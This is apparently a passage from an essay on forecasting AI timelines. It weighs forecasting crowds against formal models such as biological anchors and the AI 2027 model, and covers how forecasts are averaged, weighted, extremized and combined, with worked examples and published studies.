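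## The case for giving crowds more weight

People who favour crowds can accept most of the criticism of the AI researcher surveys. Those respondents answered quickly and alone, and were not chosen for their forecasting skill. Supporters have in mind a crowd more like a tournament team, whose members research each question, read one another's reasons, revise their answers and receive scores.

Members of a forecasting crowd can read the models. They can weigh a trend line or a simulation alongside evidence that no modeller has turned into a variable, such as a bill likely to pass or engineers' complaints that a new AI disappoints in daily use. If one member relies on a flawed model, another may spot the flaw. A good crowd forecast therefore already takes the models into account, giving them the weight its members think they deserve. Overriding that forecast with a single model's output discards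 everything else the members knew.

### Facts that no formula includes

Meehl's book began the case for formulas, but he also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. A friend then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the 90%, because the formula has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to appear in its data.

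The exception is narrow, because the friend is certain of both the fact and its effect, and few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. People who are allowed to overrule a formula in special circumstances tend to see too many of them. This would fit Grove and colleagues' finding that experts did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which supply many striking details.

Some questions about AI do contain a broken leg, a decisive fact that a formal model leaves out. Mayland's 2% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 depended on the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period, which no trend in mathematical ability would reveal. It can also help to know how an estimate was made. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was less certain than earlier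 ones. METR estimated it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test included only 19 software tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, and the AI solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A trend line fitted only to the central estimates would ignore this extra uncertainty.

This advantage shrinks over longer periods. Forecasters in 2026 can know about a law that takes effect in 2027, but not about a war or a scientific dead end in 2040. They can only make a general allowance for such events, and a modeller can do the same by widening the range of an input.

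### Why a crowd beats its average member

Crowds also benefit from simple arithmetic. Let x₁ to xₙ be the estimates of n people, m their mean and T the true value. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the person's estimate to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T).

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)².

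Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because distances above and below the mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. Suppose four people estimate when an event will happen, and it happens in 2036:

| Person | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
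|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 36 | 100 |
| B | 2034 | 4 | 36 |
| C | 2040 | 16 | 0 |
| D | 2056 | 400 | 256 |
| Average | 2040 | 114 | 98 |

The mean estimate is four years late, so its squared error is 16. This equals the average squared error of the four individual estimates (114) minus their variance (98). Person B did better than the crowd, but nobody could have known that in advance, and picking one of the four people at random would have given an expected squared error of 114.

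The Brier score is also a squared error, so the identity applies to probabilities too. If three people say 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The spread of their forecasts is 0.06, so the mean forecast of 50% scores 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25.

The mean of several models also beats the average model, so the identity supports averaging estimates whether they come from people or models. A crowd gains more from averaging only if its members differ more than the available models do. That is plausible for AI, where the models are not all independent, since METR based its short model on the AI Futures Model. The identity holds only for means, and LEAP and many other AI panels publish medians.

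### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. If each estimate in the table were ten years later, the spread would still be 98, but the average individual squared error would rise from 114 to 294. The crowd's squared error would rise from 16 to 196, because the mean would be 14 years late.

Adding more people doesn't help with this. Suppose each person's error consists of a shared part b and a personal part that averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the crowd's mean is then

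b² + σ²/n.

If b is 10 years and σ is 20 years, the expected squared error is 500 for one person, 104 for a hundred people and just over 100 for a million. The typical miss falls from about 22 years to 10 and stays there.

AI forecasters can come to share an error in several ways. The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction, as the surveys of researchers suggest. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* also warns of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. Agreement among many forecasters may then provide little independent evidence.

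Opinions about AI tend to move together. In the year to February 2024, the Metaculus community's date for a 50% chance of AGI moved from 2041 to 2031. Individual errors would largely cancel in an average of that size, so most of the movement must have come from something forecasters had in common. They may have been learning sensibly from new AI models, but that is a harder explanation to apply to 2025. According to the podcast host Wiblin (2026), expected dates moved much closer early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and by the end of it were further away than before those models appeared. At least one of those swings was probably an overreaction, and asking more people who followed the same news would not have corrected it.

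### The Good Judgment Project

The main evidence for organised crowds comes from the IARPA tournament that gave rise to the term "superforecaster". Five university groups competed to forecast the same events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

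In the tournament's first year, the organisers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and contact. Some had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes learning either to think through scenarios or to reason about probabilities. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the range of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25. In the second year, the organisers also put 60 of the best performers into five elite teams of "superforecasters".

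The table gives average second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual Brier score on a yes-or-no question. Always answering 50% would therefore score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
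| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. Their advantage had several causes, since the organisers selected them for past accuracy and then let them work together. Luck explains little of it, because people who had merely been lucky in the first year would have done worse in the second. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row.

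The experiments also support the claim that members of a crowd check one another. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone, and people in teams were more accurate still. Among people given probability training, the last-week scores (lower is better) were 0.29 for those working alone, 0.23 for those who could see others' forecasts and 0.19 for those in teams. Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

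But these scores are for individuals, not pooled forecasts. Discussion may reduce the average individual error but also draw people's estimates together, and the averaging identity shows that the smaller spread offsets some of the gain in the pooled forecast. The pooled forecasts did well too. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project beat the simple average of the crowd. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, superforecasters' combined forecasts outperformed those of the US intelligence community by about 30%.

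These comparisons are between groups of people, not between crowds and formal models. Some of the crowd's skill may have come from formulas. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to extrapolate when a quantity changes continuously, and to average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels. The results therefore give much more support to a crowd that uses models than to one that ignores them.

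### Polls against markets

The same tournament tested how best to collect people's judgments. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with prediction polls. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll, and the experiment covered 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while poll participants worked alone or in teams and competed on Brier scores.

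In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the combined probability to correct for typical miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. It did not come from an elite group, because the researchers left superforecasters out of the comparison.

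Tetlock described this result as a surprise for the theory that markets should "always win", according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. A later study, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), found that market prices miss some of what traders know, since combining prices with people's stated beliefs was more accurate than using prices alone.

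An advantage early in long questions is encouraging for forecasting AI, but a long question in this tournament lasted months, not decades. The findings also limit the case for crowds, because a plain average of the polls was less accurate than the market, and the version that beat the market used a formula to combine the answers. This fits Dawes's explanation of why formulas beat experts. It also means that a crowd's accuracy depends on a record of resolved questions from which to set the weights.

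### Choosing which curve to extend

The remaining arguments for crowds concern the failures of models. The first is that forecasters have a lot of freedom in choosing which trend to extend. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It criticized the model that the AI Futures Project had published with *AI 2027* to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of the best human programmers much faster and more cheaply.

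To test how much the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% time horizons. Both rose faster than an exponential, had three parameters, and fitted the 11 data points almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The critique then sets out six curves that someone could defend using the same data. The table shows when each would reach the two horizons that the AI Futures Project's forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder, 1.5 months and 10 years:

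| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid 2026 | mid 2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating curve | mid 2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid 2027 | mid 2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid 2029 | mid 2031 |
| The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

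The third and fifth rows differ because they use different starting dates. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but only 3.5 months for 2024 to 2025, and a forecaster had to decide whether the faster recent pace was temporary. A forecaster could justify the first row only by dismissing the earliest AI models as too weak to count.

The blogger endorsed none of the six curves and did not think them equally likely. New data can also eliminate some of them. The first two required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months by mid 2026, but the longest in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) agrees that people can draw many different lines through the data and says that this part of the critique could have appeared on the project's own blog.

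The same freedom affects short-term forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate to 24 because growth might have sped up recently, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 arrived in February, and by early March Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The change came more from judgment about which trend to follow than from the trend formula.

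Members of a crowd also have to choose trends, but supporters of crowds would say that different members choose different ones, so the pooled forecast reflects the range of reasonable choices instead of one person's preference. A modeller can get some of the same benefit by spreading weight over several curves. The *AI 2027* forecast gave 45% to a curve that grows faster than an exponential and 10% to one that grows more slowly, but a small team chose those weights.

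### Two numbers that set the date

A model can also depend heavily on a few inputs that somebody had to guess. In the superexponential version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, the time needed for n doublings is

D × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

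If the first doubling of the time horizon takes D months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then when r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only D/(1 − r) months in total. The modellers' central values were 4.5 months for D and 0.9 for r, which gives 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, even before accounting for AI speeding up research.

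This limit does not depend on the starting horizon. According to the critique, an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would, with these settings, still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. The limit depends heavily on r. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, and if it took 15% less, 30 months. Yet the original model used 10% in every superexponential simulation, with no range for uncertainty. A graph that the AI Futures Project published to illustrate the forecast used 15%.

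The modellers' reply to the nanosecond example is reasonable. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable an AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling take longer. They continue to defend superexponential growth, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given it more than 45%. But their main argument is still that the horizon will eventually become infinite, and we can't infer from that when growth will speed up or by how much.

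The estimate of the effect's size relied partly on intuition. Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others before working out what those estimates implied for r. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks gave an r of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. The new model used a median of 0.92 throughout, because 0.7 fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

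When run backwards, the model implied that help from AI had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the discrepancy to a bug in how the code estimated AI's effect on research speed. The speedup factor was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed, and the code set the halfway value at √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation only to the amounts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.

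Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. Titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, prompted other corrections as well, and together the changes moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecast came out in April 2025, so the corrections roughly doubled the expected wait. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

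Both sides can use this episode. The mistake moved the date by most of a year, and it was in a published forecast that its authors say hundreds of people had reviewed in some form. But an outsider could find it only because the code was public. The AI Futures Project also paid each critic $500.

The critique is not an argument for crowds either. Its author offers no alternative forecast and advises people to make plans that would work under very different outcomes. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, implicitly assumes something about when AI will be able to do legal work. The modellers say the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes and a model together are better than vibes alone. But a team of forecasters whose predictions are scored offers more than one person's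 vibes, and the modellers' reply does not compare their model with such a team.

### Curves that the forecast did not use

Precise calculations can also hide how much of a forecast is judgment. The *AI 2027* team's second method, which they preferred, began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks. They put that human score at 1.5, fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and guessed that scores would level off at 2.0. They reported that other ceilings barely changed the date, but they had tested only values between 1.75 and 2.25, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach the human score.

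The simulation used ranges the forecasters entered themselves instead of the fitted curve's 80% range, which ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and a colleague's from August 2025 to November 2026. The modellers reply that their write-up included these ranges and gave a reason for adjusting the curve, but they accept that it wasn't clear enough. They have since added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

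### Biological anchors

A more influential example is the biological anchors model, which Cotra published in 2020. It compares the computing power needed to train a transformative AI, one that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, with the computing power that developers can afford. Cotra estimated the first quantity, which was unknown, by analogy with biology. One kind of anchor starts from the computing capacity of the human brain and varies how far ahead the AI must be able to plan. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains another, which adds up the computation done by all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them.

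To estimate the second quantity, the growth of effective compute, Cotra projected spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. In the model, transformative AI arrives when developers can afford the effective compute needed to build it. The median arrival date was 2053.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines why Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Her forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly accurate, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Partly for that reason, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the predicted 3.6.

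A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The computing power needed was about a trillion (10¹²) times what leading AI models used in 2020. If growth is constant, closing that gap takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate of 3.6 times a year (12/log₁₀ 3.6), but about 12 years at the actual rate. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would raise growth to about 8.3 times a year and cut the wait to 13 years. This calculation is simpler than the full models but agrees well with later work. Tom Davidson's extended version of Cotra's model, published in 2023, had a median of 2043. With John Crox's updated figures in 2025, it gave 2030.

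The 30% figure was largely a judgment. Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative AI. Progress at the frontier was faster than the AlexNet rate, probably because hard tasks leave more room for improvement than easy ones, so the data were unrepresentative and the adjustment made the error worse.

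Cotra had described this as the least researched part of the model, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time. But a reader who saw only the median date, or the many curves behind it, could easily have missed how much the result depended on one lightly researched number. Marius Hobbhahn, another early critic, objected that the model's forecast was overconfident because it gave such inputs single values instead of ranges. The model put the chance of dates as early as today's typical forecasts below 10%.

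Combining several anchors could not have solved this problem, because they all used the same projections of affordable computing power and averaging would not remove an error in those projections. The retrospective argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and dropping all but the most plausible would have barely changed the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is much harsher. It accepts averaging noisy measurements of the same thing, but not estimates from someone who doesn't understand the subject well enough for any of them to be near the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had made a similar objection to Cotra's method, and expected AI sooner.

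Other critics suspect that the expected answer influenced the judgments. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, other inputs might have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter did not accuse anyone of deliberate deception, and nobody can check what would have happened. The same pressure could affect a crowd, whose members also know which dates sound reasonable.

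Cotra came to expect transformative AI much sooner than the model implied. By 2022, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research that year, which some other forecasters thought a little high. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than the January forecasts implied.

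The failure of biological anchors is not a strong argument for crowds, because the crowds of the time did no better. The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers both gave medians around 2060 for machines that can do every task, later than the model's 2053 for transformative AI. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the judgment that 2053 was far too late also depends on other forecasts, and the median expert on LEAP still gave 2050 for AGI in the spring of 2026.

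## The case for combining the two

Someone with forecast dates from both a model and a crowd can average them instead of choosing one. A model can extend an exponential trend that people find hard to picture, and a crowd can account for a law or a shortage that the model leaves out. If the two go wrong for different reasons, some of their errors cancel in the average, even if nobody knows which source is better. The gain depends on how much worse the weaker source is and how often both miss in the same direction.

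### How much weight each source should get

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They assumed that neither source is biased, so that its errors average out to zero over many forecasts. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical sizes of the two sources' errors (their standard deviations), and let r be the error correlation. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the sources nearly always miss together. If the first source gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

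w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁s₂.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

w = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

Suppose the first source is typically wrong by 1 year and the second by 1.5 years. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, the first source's weight is (2.25 − 0.3)/(3.25 − 0.6), or about 0.74. The table shows how this weight changes with the correlation, and the typical error with the best weights and with equal ones.

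| Error correlation | Best weight on the first source | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the first source's weight is above 1 and the second's is slightly negative. If the first source's date were 2035 and the second's were 2045, the best combination would fall a few months before 2035. This is because the second source has more of the shared error, so when its date is later, the first source's date is probably a little late as well. The first source's weight exceeds 1 whenever the correlation r is greater than s₁/s₂, which is 0.67 here.

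Few people would trust a negative weight in practice, but a less accurate source still adds nothing if it mostly repeats the better source's mistakes. This matters for AI because forecasters read the models and modellers read the surveys, so their mistakes may overlap.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters do not know the error sizes or the correlation, so they estimate them from past forecasts. Economists have repeatedly found that weights based on these estimates do no better than a plain average, and often worse. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set* (2004), after simple averages performed well compared with more elaborate methods.

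*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the frequent success of simple averages over weighted ones to errors in estimating the weights. A slightly wrong weight adds little error to the combined forecast, so equal weights do little harm when the sources are about equally good. Weights estimated from a short record can add more error.

The formula shows how many resolved questions it takes for estimated weights to beat equal ones on average. Suppose the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.2, past questions are independent, and error sizes stay constant. If the second source's errors are 50% larger than the first's, fewer than ten questions are enough. If they are only 10% larger, the best weight for the first source is 0.56, and it takes more than 100 questions to improve on 0.5.

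Dawes's equally weighted admissions formula beat the fitted one for the same reason. Choosing weights is harder for AI questions than this calculation assumes, because the questions are not independent (one impressive AI model can resolve several at once) and nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for someone who can't tell which source is better.

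An equal average of the two sources isn't always better than the more accurate source alone. If their typical errors are 1 and 1.5 years, the average is better only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. Someone with good reason to think one source is much better should give it more weight.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

When the forecasts are probabilities, the person combining them must also choose whether to average the probabilities or their log-odds. Suppose a model gives an event a 95% chance and a crowd gives it 40%. The mean probability is 67.5%. The odds are 19 to 1 for the model and 2 to 3 for the crowd. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to odds is the same as taking the square root of their product, √(19 × 0.667) ≈ 3.56, which corresponds to a probability of about 78%.

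| Model | Crowd | Mean probability | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 40% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 16% |

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to whichever source is closer to certainty, which is right only if that source has strong evidence and isn't just overconfident. Overconfidence is a greater danger with simulations, because their raw output leaves out the chance that the model's equations are wrong. If an event never happens in 1,000 simulated histories, the model's raw probability is 0%, its log-odds are minus infinity, and the pooled forecast is 0% whatever the crowd thinks. Anyone combining the two forecasts should therefore either move such extreme outputs away from 0% and 100% before averaging log-odds, or average the probabilities instead.

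Mean probabilities have the opposite fault. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that when well-calibrated sources differ, the average of their probabilities is not well calibrated. It tends to be too close to the middle.

### Extremizing

Forecasters often correct a pooled forecast by pushing it away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. This is called extremizing. Suppose two people start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Doubling the average log-odds gives the same result.

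*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a second justification. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors in forecasts near either end mostly pull the average towards the middle.

Extremizing backfires when the sources share their evidence. If two people reached 70% by reading the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%, and extremizing it to 84% is overconfident. A crowd that has studied a model also shares evidence with it.

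Extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, can push it in the wrong direction when the base rate is not 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and two people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they justify a probability of about 54%. But because 20% is below 50%, doubling the log-odds lowers the pooled forecast to about 6%. Many questions about AI concern unprecedented events with low base rates, so anyone who extremizes has to choose a baseline to push the forecast away from.

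### Mixtures of people and models in business

Blattberg and Hoch (1990) ran the best-known test of an equal mixture of model and expert forecasts in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. They studied five business forecasting problems, in which buyers predicted demand for catalogue fashion items or managers predicted how many customers would redeem coupons. For each problem, they fitted a statistical model to past data and compared its forecasts with the experts'.

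A forecast that weighted the model and the manager equally beat both in every case. On average, the share of variation it explained was 0.09 higher than that of the better single source, an improvement of 16%. The managers applied their knowledge inconsistently, but they knew some things that the model left out.

Many companies combine the two differently, by letting staff adjust a computer's forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

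A large adjustment probably had a specific reason, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, whereas a small one may have been just tinkering. Forecasters of AI make similar adjustments, as Cotra did to a trend in Planned Obsolescence and the AI Futures Project does to its model's output. But supply-chain staff see the result of each adjustment within weeks and have many chances to learn which kinds help.

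### Forecasting epidemics

Epidemics are closer to AI in that both can grow exponentially. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) built a website where volunteers drew the curve they expected a flu season to follow. Each week they merged the drawings into one forecast and compared it with those of several statistical systems. Over the US flu seasons of 2014–15 and 2015–16, the merged human forecast was often more accurate, especially when predicting a few weeks ahead.

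In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts from a small crowd of researchers and volunteers with those from two epidemiological models and an ensemble, a combined forecast built from the other models that research teams had submitted to a shared platform. They scored forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, penalizing both wide ranges and ranges that missed the outcome.

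In forecasts made two weeks ahead, the crowd's score on cases was 0.89 times the ensemble's (lower is better), even though the crowd was overconfident. On deaths, it was 1.26 times the ensemble's. A plausible reason is that deaths follow reported cases after a fairly regular delay, which suits a model, while new cases depend on how people and governments react.

These comparisons show that the better source can change from one quantity to another within the same epidemic, which is a reason to keep both. Someone who picked a source for its record on cases would have had the worse one for deaths. The comparisons do not show that an average of crowd and models would have beaten both.

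### Epoch AI's review

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, five from formal models and five from the judgment of individuals or groups. Staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgment by how likely they thought its source was to be well calibrated.

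Biological anchors got half of the weight among the models. Another 28% went to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook version of this method, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial after n failures. Davidson used variants with a lower starting probability. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, got the largest weight among the judgments (40%).

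The first two rows of the table are Epoch AI's results. The third is a simple average of them.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |
| Equal mixture | 16.5% | 42% | 71% | around 2060 |

Epoch AI did not combine the model forecasts with the judgment-based ones. It treated the models as a starting point for forming an opinion, and the judgments as conclusions people had reached after considering models and other evidence. On that view, averaging the two would count the models twice. The sources also forecast somewhat different events, from transformative AI to a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test.

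The weights reflected each staff member's own judgment. One gave biological anchors 0.83 and semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. The first set of weights implies about a 41% chance by 2050 and the second about 26%. Epoch AI warned that the choice of pooling method mattered even more. It averaged probabilities for the models and log-odds for the judgments.

A LessWrong reader commenting on Epoch AI's review raised a deeper problem: the sources had influenced one another. Cotra's personal forecast, one of the judgments, was itself based on biological anchors. She had discussed the subject at length with Holden Karnofsky, another of the individuals. The forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken biological anchors into account. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and gave more weight to semi-informative priors, which did not depend on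 the same reasoning.

The objection is sound but incomplete. Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress could have affected several of the ten sources, and no reweighting of them would have removed its effect. But the Bates and Granger formula weights sources by accuracy as well as independence. Semi-informative priors gave an 11% chance by 2050, so more weight on them would have moved the combined date later. Since then, Cotra, the Metaculus community and the modellers who updated biological anchors have all moved their forecasts much earlier. If they are right, semi-informative priors, the most independent source, were also among the least accurate.

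### Letting a crowd fill in a model

A crowd and a model can also divide the work, with a formal argument supplying the structure and people supplying the numbers. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lends itself to this. It breaks the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
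| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
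| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%, though he later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. In 2023, he published superforecasters' estimates for the same premises, which Good Judgment had collected. Their overall probability was well below his. Such a gap is easier to discuss when the two sides can compare their numbers for each premise instead of arguing about the total.

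Multiplying the estimates for six premises compounds any bias they share. If caution puts each estimate a tenth below its correct value, the product is too low by almost half (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

The order of pooling also matters. Suppose an argument has two premises. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Each forecaster thinks the conclusion has a 9% chance. If an organiser averages the answers to each premise first, both premises come out at 50% and the conclusion at 25%, nearly three times what either forecaster believes. The organiser can avoid this by multiplying each forecaster's numbers before pooling.

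### AI systems as a third source

Since 2024, AI forecasting systems have become a serious third source of forecasts. They usually combine one or more language models with software that searches for news, splits a question into parts and merges several attempts at an answer. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart. By August, the forecaster Robert de Neufville agreed in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close. He had doubted AI systems a year earlier and has since worked with one of the companies that make them. A bot was then leading Metaculus's summer competition.

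The Forecasting Research Institute made the most contested claim later in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named AI system had done before.

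The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the original superforecaster sample and the latest AI models in its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had no questions in common. The institute compares them by adjusting scores for the difficulty of each question. It acknowledges that this comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

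Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the age of the human forecasts and to how they were made. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and rarely revised their answers, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines, since even some of the "market" ones, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, depend on a database. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point about teams is based on randomized experiments.

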